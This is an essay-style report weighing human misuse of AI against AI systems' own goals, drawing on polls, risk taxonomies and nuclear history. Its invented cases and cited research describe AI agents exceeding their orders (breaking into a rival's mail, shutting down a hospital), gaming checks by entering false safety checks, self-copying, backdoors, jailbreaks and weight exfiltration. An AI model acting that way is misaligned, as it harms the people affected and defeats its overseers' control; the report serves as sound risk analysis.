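# Is human misuse of AI a stronger reason for concern than AI's own goals?

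## What the two worries are and what "stronger reason" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that write, plan, program and hold conversations, which until recently only people could do. Many people fear that such systems could do great harm, but they disagree about where the harm would come from. One worry is that criminals, armies or governments could use AI against others. The other is that the systems themselves might pursue goals that nobody wanted. People new to the subject often conclude that humans are the real danger, because humans built nuclear weapons and AI learns from humans.

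Americans lean the same way. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from late September, 52 percent of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many people hold both fears. The survey behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own and even more worry about people using the models to harm others, so the two groups must overlap. These polls measure what people fear, which may not be the greater danger.

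### Three claims inside one question

The short argument runs together three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One worry is that people will misuse AI as they might misuse nuclear arms. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what they want. This worry differs from the fear that AI might help start a nuclear war, although the two overlap in practice. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Chan write that many AI researchers think the nuclear danger lies with people, nations or groups who would use AI to wipe out their adversaries. People could also misuse AI without using weapons. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate concerns, according to Gizmodo's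 *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raises a concern closer to the second. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get nearly everything they read and hear through AI.

Another claim is that AI picks up human vices from human data. Amodei holds a version of it. He wrote that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training text, in a passage that appears in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He has also pointed to the many science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel, which could shape how a model behaves; *Soup of Numbers and Operations* reproduces that passage. If the claim about vices is true, it adds to the danger from AI itself, although people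 tend to offer it as a reason to fear humans more than machines. If a model learned spite from its training text and then harmed someone whom no user had asked it to harm, the fault would have originated with humans, but nobody would have misused the model, so there would be no wrongdoer to catch or disarm.

The remaining claim is that AI is dangerous because of its own goals. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. A system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers and users want, even if what they want is bad, so an AI that faithfully helps a murderer counts as aligned. It is misaligned if it pursues something they did not want. Klare (2026) gives a strong version of the claim in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, in which a superintelligent AI would be a construct "with its own aspirations and preferences" and would owe its makers no loyalty. Ortutay and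 Chan describe a more modest version, in which the AI needs no malice and harms humans because they are in the way of its goal. The modest version is the one to test because it assumes much less about what goes on inside the machine.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Whether AI can develop vices or goals depends on how developers make it. Most of the leading systems are built on a language model, a large network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The model gets its abilities from training rather than from instructions written by programmers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and useful patterns emerge from that process.

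In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text, mostly written by humans, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is kind or true. A model that predicts well has to be able to continue a swindler's letter as capably as a nurse's, which is why the claim about human vices is worth considering.

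The result, which developers call a base model, continues text and has no settled manner until post-training gives it one. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, and they apply reinforcement learning, which makes whatever behaviour earned a reward more likely. Sometimes human raters supply the reward by marking the answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply it, for example by testing whether a program works. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever passed, which can include a trick that satisfied the check without solving the problem.

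Developers surround the model with ordinary software, or "scaffolding", that lets the model's output operate a web browser, a memory file or a whole computer. An agent is a system like this that carries out tasks over many steps without a human approving each one. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that keeps crashing. The model outputs a command to open the file, and the scaffolding runs the command and returns the contents as new text. The model's next output changes a line, and the scaffolding runs the program again and returns any error message. This repeats until the program works or the time runs out.

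It makes sense to say that such an agent has an objective. The test is whether a system reaches the same end by another route when its usual one is blocked. A chess program passes this test because it opens a second line of attack when its opponent closes the first, yet hardly anyone thinks it wants to win. Having an objective in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. An agent's objective comes partly from the user's request and partly from training. The part from training is hard to inspect because researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

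Some sceptics have a stronger notion of goals in mind. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on its own motivations, and sees little evidence of volition in the best-known incidents. It also grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. This doubt about volition does not undermine the behavioural definition. A harder problem is that the definition is so broad. An agent that works towards a functioning program for one afternoon has an objective in this sense, but the fear about AI's own goals concerns objectives that last from task to task, or that justify steps far beyond what the user asked for. The definition does not guarantee that training produces such objectives.

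### Three meanings of "stronger reason"

Calling one danger a stronger reason for concern than another can mean that it is more likely, that it would be worse if it happened, or that the same effort would reduce it more. People who argue about AI often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Which danger is likelier depends on which events we count. If fraud counts, misuse is clearly likelier, because criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes state-associated attackers who use AI in their operations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and concludes from evidence before December 2025 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. But comparing a common crime with a rare catastrophe tells us very little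 about which danger is likelier. For that, we have to compare disasters of roughly the same size over the same period.

Severity depends on how many people suffer and whether the survivors can recover. An AI system that nobody could ever bring back under control would rank near the top on both measures. A dictatorship that used obedient AI to make itself permanent might too, so severity does not automatically favour the worry about AI's own goals.

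Reducibility, the amount by which a given effort lowers expected harm, matters to anyone deciding what to do next. A government with one more million to spend needs to know how much harm the money would prevent, and spending it on a terrible danger that nothing can lessen would prevent none. Official language tends to leave out reducibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes institutions acting in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of risks. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, *p* × *s*, where *p* is now the probability of the event and *s* is the size of the damage.

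An example with invented numbers shows how the meanings of "stronger reason" can give different answers. In one year out of ten, an arsonist in a town sets a fire that kills two people. An old dam above the town has a one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, and its failure would kill a thousand. Arson is a hundred times likelier, but a dam failure would be five hundred times worse, and the dam also leads in expected deaths, with 1 a year against 0.2. Suppose the council can afford only one measure. Night patrols would halve the arson and save an average of 0.1 lives a year, while dam repairs for the same money would cut the chance of failure by only a twentieth and save 0.05. The council should pay for the patrols, although the dam is the greater danger. But if an engineer finds that keeping the water lower would halve the chance of failure at the same cost, that measure would save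 0.5 lives a year, and the council should choose it instead, even though the original risks from arson and the dam haven't changed.

Quinnipiac's pollsters asked only which danger concerned people more. Some of the 52 percent who chose misuse may have meant that it is more likely, others that it is worse, and others that society could do something about it.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

The disagreement became very public in September 2026, after reports that AI agents had broken into real companies' computers during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment science team at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, in a post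 that NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reproduces. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The technology journalist Carl Franzen took the other side in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), a column for VentureBeat. Franzen sees a much higher risk in people who misuse AI, or who train it and send it on destructive missions. He fears AI itself less because he thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did turn hostile, people could fight back with many tools, including comparably powerful AIs on their side.

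Both camps are talking mainly about AI beyond the models of 2026. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve AI systems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Hubinger's posts do not compare misuse with AI's own goals, so he and Franzen could agree that misuse is the likelier source of harm in general. They disagree about whether intelligence brings goodwill towards humans. If it did, a superintelligence would need no special plan to keep it from killing people. Franzen's second reason also depends on this disputed point, because comparably powerful AIs will be on humanity's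 side only if somebody has worked out how to align them. Franzen could reply that several systems need not all fail in the same way at the same time, which is a fair but limited answer.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said that some of the alarm could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach their stock market listings. Coxon denies that it is a stunt, and he had already given up his job. Outsiders can hardly tell who is sincere, so they have to judge mainly by the arguments and the record.

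This report begins with how to tell human misuse from an AI's own doing, since many real cases mix the two. It then covers three claims, about how far the nuclear comparison holds, whether AI picks up harmful tendencies from human data, and why objectives could be dangerous even without misuse. Next is the record of 2025 and 2026, including what agents did without being asked and what people did with AI. Weighing the two worries comes after that, because a measure that reduces one risk can raise the other. The judgment about which worry the evidence supports, and what would change the answer, depends on all of these steps, so it comes last.

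## How to tell human misuse from an AI's own doing

Harm done with AI usually involves a user's instruction, the company that built the system, and the system's own actions. Two questions help to separate these causes. Would the harm have happened if the same user had used an AI that did only what the user wanted? Would it have happened if someone who meant well had used the same AI?

"User" here means whoever directs the system, which may be a customer, an army or the company that built it. The user counts as wanting only what they would have approved if asked beforehand, which can be narrower than their literal instruction. The questions apply to each harm separately, since a single episode can contain several.

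| Would the harm have happened with an obedient AI? | Would it have happened with a well-meaning user? | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Misuse |
| No | Yes | The AI's own doing, through misalignment or malfunction |
| No | No | Mixed: it took both a bad user and an AI that went further |
| Yes | Yes | Neither: an honest error or a structural risk |

### Six invented cases

A swindler tells an agent to write to pensioners, posing as their bank, and collect their savings, and the agent does so. This is misuse, because the swindler needed only obedience from the agent and a decent person would never have given the order. Although ChaosGPT sounds like an AI acting on its own goals, it was also misuse, because a person chose its monstrous goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how an open-source project bypassed the safety filters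 of the language model GPT-4 and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but could do little more.

In the second case, the manager of a building firm tells an agent to win a public contract by Friday and to "do whatever it takes". The agent finds a leaked password, reads a rival's mail and undercuts the rival's bid. If this horrifies the manager, the break-in was the AI's own doing, because an AI that kept to his wishes would have bid honestly. But if he half expected something like this and preferred not to know, an obedient AI would have broken in as well, and the case is misuse. The test shows that the answer depends on what the manager wanted, but it can't establish what that was. Perhaps even he couldn't say. In the discussion under his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*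 (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), the AI researcher David Krueger remarks that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications".

Suppose a blackmailer orders an AI agent to lock a company's files until the company pays. To increase the pressure, the agent also shuts down a hospital on the same network, though the blackmailer never wanted this. Locking the files is plainly human misuse. But the hospital would not have been harmed without both a criminal to launch the attack and an agent that went beyond its orders.

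A case with a bad user is not always mixed, though. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger considers someone who tries to become dictator using an AI he has failed to align. Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the user's intentions make no difference if he is completely unable to get what he wants from the AI. The test gives the same answer, provided that the same AI would also have escaped a well-meaning user's control.

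In the fourth case, two rival states each let AI direct their response to attacks because neither dares to respond more slowly than the other. Shots at a border lead to a counterstrike and then to another, and thousands of people die before any minister can intervene. Both systems did what the generals wanted, and both governments meant only to defend themselves. This is structural risk, harm that comes from competition or institutions without anyone intending it or any system disobeying. Steven Byrnes, another of Krueger's commenters, imagines a war in which AIs on both sides wipe out humanity in the crossfire, and he calls that neither an accident nor misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues use invented numbers to show how sensible leaders could take such a risk. A leader who expects a 99 percent chance of losing a war without AI weapons may accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of them,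 even if that means a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

Markets can produce the same pattern. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

Ignorance can also produce two yeses. Suppose a farmer asks an AI for the cheapest way to clear weeds, follows the advice and poisons a stream that he didn't know was there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offer a way to tell such cases from structural ones, in which changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk roughly the same. The farmer would have spared the stream if he had known about it, but the general's case is structural because a more cautious general would have faced the same rival, and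 his government might well have replaced him. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Suppose a company skips the last month of tests on an agent for pharmacies so that it can release it before a competitor does. During training, the agent was rewarded for closing orders quickly, and it now closes them without checking whether a patient's medicines are safe to take together. Patients fall ill. The pharmacists' good intentions did not prevent this, so by the test the harm was the AI's own doing. Most people would still blame the company, and rightly, since the test is about how the harm came about and does not settle who is responsible for it.

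### Where the classifications put a reckless developer

Published classifications of AI risk differ in how they divide it. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the usual division into misuse and accidents (harm from systems that behave in unintended ways). They argued that it considers only the last step in a chain of causes, and they added structure as a third perspective. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914, which nobody had misused and which ran as intended. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one disputed reading helped to cause and widen the First World War.

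One example of recklessness is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. On this account, a reckless developer caused the accident, which also had structural causes. Hiring more engineers might help, but the pressure would remain until regulation or legal liability changed it.

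Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the system). A reckless developer can fall under all four. A company that skips tests for fear of a rival belongs under the AI race, alongside the example of Ford, which planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. If the company skips tests because it has a poor safety culture, the risk is organisational. In the chapter on malicious use, they warn that "recklessness can be equally dangerous" and describe a research team that publishes a biology model to save lives, after which someone else uses the model to make a weapon. The pharmacy agent's habit of closing orders is a small case of proxy gaming, the pursuit of a flawed objective, which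 they put under rogue AIs.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe comes, the most likely reason will be that people failed to agree to end AI races. They haven't calculated this, but if their judgment is right, comparing only misuse and AI's own goals leaves out the main cause of the danger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, so the pharmacy agent would count as one. The report discusses haste like the company's under risk management, where it notes that the pace of development can push developers to put speed first. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices, result from widespread use of AI across society. This category is narrower than structural risk, and the two racing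 states don't fit neatly under any of the three headings.

These classifications can differ without one of them being wrong. *TASRA* points out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case without helping anyone. A classification is useful if it reveals a risk that people had missed or points to something they could do about it. Whether carelessness is counted on the human side or the machine side matters most when comparing the two worries, because it can change the totals a great deal.

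Krueger refuses to call it either accident or misuse. He thinks "accident" excuses developers by making an obvious risk look unforeseeable, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that a number of somewhat selfish people will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He believes most existential risk from AI is structural, much like climate change. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that "accident" does convey blame when a company sells a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Byrnes gave up the contrast between accident and misuse but defended a simpler one, between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and an AI that does what they never wanted. This distinction is close to the question about the obedient AI, and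 it holds up fairly well against Krueger's criticism because it doesn't depend on who was careless.

### Ngo's case against the distinction

Richard Ngo wants to drop even that. He meant his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), which drew on his research at OpenAI, as a provocation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) He argues that people now use AI as a tool, but that misusing an agent will mean telling it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, the events look much the same as if the agent had formed the plan alone. Suppose an agent copies itself onto strangers' computers and moves stolen money to pay for more computers. A bank that notices the transfers cannot tell from them whether a person ordered them.

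Many technical defences against the two are also similar, according to Ngo. Monitoring users' requests takes much of the same equipment as monitoring an AI's actions. A saboteur might plant a "backdoor" in a model, so that certain inputs make it behave completely differently. Detecting a backdoor is similar to detecting a model that behaves well until it changes course of its own accord. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. It usually comes from a human, but another AI could send one in a hidden message.

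Ngo thinks that, for governments, who the actor is and how large it is matter more than whether a human or an AI started the trouble. Armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as something terrorists might build with freely available models. The terrorist threat is a reason to restrict those models. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and if they are the main threat, open publication might even help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

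Ngo therefore proposes a new unit, the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He says outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Ngo's argument is persuasive once harm is under way, when the urgent job is to detect and contain it. It is much weaker for prevention, because the first step, which Ngo plays down, is often the one people could have stopped. Identity checks on customers might have kept the swindler from using the agent, but they would have done nothing for the pharmacy's patients. Better training would have helped the patients, but it would also have given the swindler a more dependable agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see a trade-off between the two dangers, which bears on how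 to weigh them.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also keep the distinction because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out Google DeepMind's approach to harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Against misuse, they would restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and protect model weights from theft. Against misalignment, they would improve human supervision during training, with AI assistance, and treat the finished model as an untrusted insider. But monitoring and access controls appear on both lists, which supports Ngo's view. Shah and colleagues also accept that the categories overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. They would respond to that case with measures against both dangers.

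A commenter on Krueger's post made a similar point about guns, arguing that different causes of harm need different remedies. Better safety protocols can prevent an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and wars call for better international relations. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike a gun. That is true, since a gun never chooses its own target, but remedies for AI harms can still differ by cause.

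Blame also depends on the first step. If the building manager ordered the break-in, punishing him may deter other managers. If he gave a careless but honest instruction, the better response may be a duty to supervise agents, or a claim against the company that sold him the agent. A court could not choose between these responses if it knew only that a coalition of one man and one agent had broken into a mailbox. Ngo's unit also has gaps. His definition excludes the pharmacy agent and a lone poisoner who wants deaths but not power. The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply to a government that uses AI to entrench itself through laws it has passed.

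Ngo's argument still helps in judging which worry is the stronger reason for concern. If monitoring protects against both thieves and disobedient agents, part of the money spent on one danger also reduces the other. The two dangers then differ less in how much they can be reduced than one might expect from their separate names.

### How sorting goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to count negligence as misuse. Humans build and run every AI system, so if human carelessness counts as misuse, misuse is the stronger concern by definition. The pharmacy company meant no harm, and keeping criminals away from its agent would not have protected any patients. Byrnes reports that newcomers who hear about extinction from AI often assume that somebody must want it to happen, even after he has repeatedly told them that he means the case where nobody does.

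People who worry about AI's own goals can mistakenly treat every malfunction as evidence of a goal. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that manages a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They call this a mistake and reserve "misalignment" for cases where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowingly". A practical check is to supply the missing information or block the harmful route, and see what the system does. If the grid agent then spares the line, the harm came from missing information. If a pharmacy's software refuses to close an order without a safety check, and an AI agent starts entering false checks, the agent has an objective in the behavioural sense. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary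 engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce them. A count of malfunctions that mixes invented facts with attempts to evade control is therefore weak evidence about AI's own goals.

Choosing a label can also end the discussion too early. After the break-ins of 2026, one person could point out that humans had set up the tests and another that agents had carried out the attacks, and both would be right. Neither description shows how likely a worse case is or what would prevent it. The label "structural" can also be applied too broadly. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, warns that the category has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. Competition lies behind nearly every AI product, so almost any harm could qualify. In the pharmacy case, competition explains why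 the company skipped its tests, but the agent closed unsafe orders because of how it was trained, so a regulator who wants to prevent a repeat has to address both.

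## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Those who fear misuse most often cite the atomic bomb, the clearest case of people turning a new science into mass killing. They seldom spell out the argument, which has more steps than it seems to:

1. Humans built nuclear weapons and used them on two cities.
2. They have kept such weapons ready ever since, so they are still willing to use the most destructive means they have.
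3. AI will be at least as powerful as nuclear weapons.
4. Humans will therefore probably use AI for destruction as well.
5. Nuclear weapons do harm only when people decide to use them, and the same will be true of AI.
6. Human misuse is therefore the main danger of AI.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that AI, like the bomb, will do harm only when people decide it should. Without that claim, the argument shows at most that misuse is one serious danger. The claim that people are willing to do such harm is also less certain than it looks, because the nuclear record since 1945 is mixed.

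### The attacks of 1945 and three near-uses

American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Wellerstein, 2020) reports that everyone who has tried to count the dead agrees the number is probably unknowable. Published figures cluster around two totals, according to an extract on the history site Bunk. Estimates made in the 1940s put the dead at about 110,000, with 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. A 1977 re-estimation put them at about 210,000, with 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. Hiroshima's city government estimates that about 140,000 people had died there by December 1945, with a possible range of 130,000 to 150,000, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?* (2018).

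The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were misuse by the definition given for AI, although people who defend them as a way to end the war would reject the word. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since, but it could have happened on several occasions.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. A destroyer's depth charges almost hit the hull by accident, and the US military did not know the submarine carried a nuclear weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington, describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines in the area. American tactics blinded and disoriented B-59's commander, who panicked and nearly launched a nuclear torpedo, according to History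 News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger*.

Accounts of how close the captain came to using the torpedo rely on the memories of very few witnesses. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, gave his account at a Moscow conference 35 years later, and the National Security Archive takes it as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo. *Papers*, a 2002 press report in the Lawrence Journal-World, goes further and credits Arkhipov's intervention alone with stopping an attack.

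In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system wrongly signalled that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm false. If he had believed it, the Soviet leadership would have had grounds to launch its own weapons, according to Erin Dumbacher's analysis in Foreign Affairs (summarised in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*).

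In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the crews had not received the notice. Specialists still disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the alarm.

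Nobody in these cases set out to start a nuclear war. B-59's captain was cut off and exhausted, Petrov's equipment was wrong, and the radar crews were missing a document. President Kennedy had foreseen this kind of danger. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recalls a speech to the United Nations in which Kennedy imagined a nuclear sword hanging over humanity that could fall "by accident or miscalculation or by madness".

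This weakens the argument that misuse is the stronger reason for concern, which depends on cases in which people choose destruction. In the best-known cases after 1945, people could have caused it by mistake. Under the test that separates misuse from an AI's own actions, Petrov's alarm was a malfunction, and the other two cases were closer to honest errors that rivalry made dangerous.

A proponent of the misuse view can answer that the errors mattered only because governments had deliberately kept weapons ready to fire, and that leaders have also made deliberate nuclear threats. Secret deliberations also leave fewer traces than dramatic rescues, so the famous near-uses may not be typical. Both points are fair, but the answer shifts the concern from bad actors to how rival states arm themselves. The remedies for that are hotlines, longer warning times and arms control, which would be needed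 even if every leader meant well.

### What 81 quiet years can show

Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He takes the decades without a nuclear attack as evidence that the spread of nuclear weapons does not lead to nuclear conflict, and concludes that unchecked AI is the greater threat. A short calculation shows how strongly those decades support his inference about nuclear weapons.

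Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is the same every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of 81 years in a row without an attack is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. The last column of the table covers the next 50 years, using the same reasoning.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Probability of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years |
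|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 78% |

If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack were 1 percent, there would still be an almost even chance of going 81 years without one, so this record is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. It does count against much higher figures, because a yearly risk above about 3.6 percent would put the probability of so long a run below 5 percent.

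Someone who in 1945 thought the three rates in the table equally likely should, after 81 quiet years, put the probability of the lowest rate at about 64 percent and of the highest at about 6 percent. Their expected risk falls substantially, from about 1.4 percent a year to about 0.5 percent, but the remaining danger is still considerable.

The calculation also can't tell restraint from luck. It treats 1962 as one more quiet year, exactly like a year in which no submarine captain lost his nerve. Some of the quiet surely came from leaders who did not want to kill millions of people, some from fear of retaliation, and some from men like Arkhipov and Petrov being on duty. A war that killed nearly everyone would also have left nobody to do the sum, so survivors will always find a past without one. (A limited strike would have left plenty of people to count it.)

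No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Hiroshima alone doesn't prove that humans will use whatever they build. The full record suggests that governments can hold a terrible weapon for decades without using it, though nobody knows the risk of doing so to within a factor of ten. Whether even this limited conclusion applies to AI depends on how similar the two technologies are.

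### Where warheads and AI differ

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. A trained AI model is a file. Training a leading model still takes a huge number of specialised chips, so governments could monitor that stage much as they monitor uranium. But once somebody steals or publishes the weights, others can copy them for almost nothing, and no inspector can collect all the copies. This strengthens the worry about misuse, because many more people can get hold of a dangerous system. It also adds to the worry about AI's own goals, since a program, unlike a warhead, could in principle copy itself to another computer.

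*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons. Everyone knows who they are, and their rivals watch them constantly. If an AI system has a hundred million users and one in a million wants to commit mass murder, that is a hundred people. Most of them would lack the skill or run into safeguards, but the restraint of nine governments is very little evidence of how those hundred people would behave. The number of people with access therefore mainly strengthens the worry about misuse. The number of copies matters more for the worry about AI's own goals. People differ, and most would refuse to help a murderer, but copies of one model share the same weights, so a harmful objective in one is probably present in all of them.

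Deterrence also works differently. Kluth recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Two such rivals can reach a kind of stability when they face each other repeatedly, which Kluth thinks happened in the Cold War.

That stability requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker has something to lose. A missile's path shows where it came from, but people who attack through software can often hide, so deterrence protects less well against misuse of AI than against nuclear attack. It may not work at all on a misaligned AI, because retaliation threatens cities and lives that the system may not value. Kluth notes that AI does not intrinsically share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Weak deterrence therefore adds more to the worry about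 AI's own goals than to the worry about misuse, since a state that misuses AI still has cities to lose.

Civilian use is the difference that matters most for policy. The main peaceful benefit of nuclear technology is electricity, and a government could scrap all its bombs without losing it. With AI, the useful system and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief, so a general taboo on using it isn't achievable, and safeguards have to sort good requests from bad ones. This makes misuse harder to reduce. It also gives a misaligned agent more opportunity to do harm, because people will give useful agents lasting access to accounts, factories and networks.

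These differences make the bomb a poor example for people who worry about misuse, because nuclear weapons are unusually easy to control. They would make a stronger case by arguing that AI lacks most of what has kept nuclear weapons under control.

### What a warhead cannot show

A warhead has no objective and does not change course to get around an obstacle. A guided missile has an objective in a limited sense, since its steering corrects for wind, but engineers fixed both its target and the few corrections it can make. Therefore, no nuclear weapon has ever pursued a goal its owners had not chosen.

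That absence would be the same whether or not objectives are dangerous. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose one person thinks that an AI with unwanted objectives would be a catastrophe, and another thinks that it would be harmless. Because warheads have no objectives, both people would have predicted the same behaviour from them, so 81 years of experience with warheads gives neither a reason to change their mind.

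One possible reply is that AI is a tool like a missile and always will be. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, comes close to this when he likens the tests in which AI agents broke into companies' networks to a disastrous demonstration of a guided missile that veered off course after humans had launched it. The comparison usefully explains the surprise without attributing bad intentions to a machine. But an agent that gets around one obstacle after another to finish a task is doing something no faulty missile does, whether or not it wants anything, because a stray missile simply lands wherever its fault takes it. The claim that AI systems will remain tools in the missile's sense has to rest on evidence about AI, and the nuclear comparison adds nothing to that evidence.

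Another reply is that gunpowder, poison gas and aircraft also did harm through human hands, so it would be odd if AI were the exception. This is a better argument than the one from the bomb alone, and it gives a reason to start out sceptical about danger from AI's own goals. But none of those inventions could carry out a plan of many steps without someone approving each one. They are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles them in the respect that matters, and whether it does is in dispute.

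People also argue that humans are the danger either way, because humans will choose to build any AI that goes wrong. That choice may make them responsible for the harm but, as with the pharmacy agent, the harm would still not be misuse.

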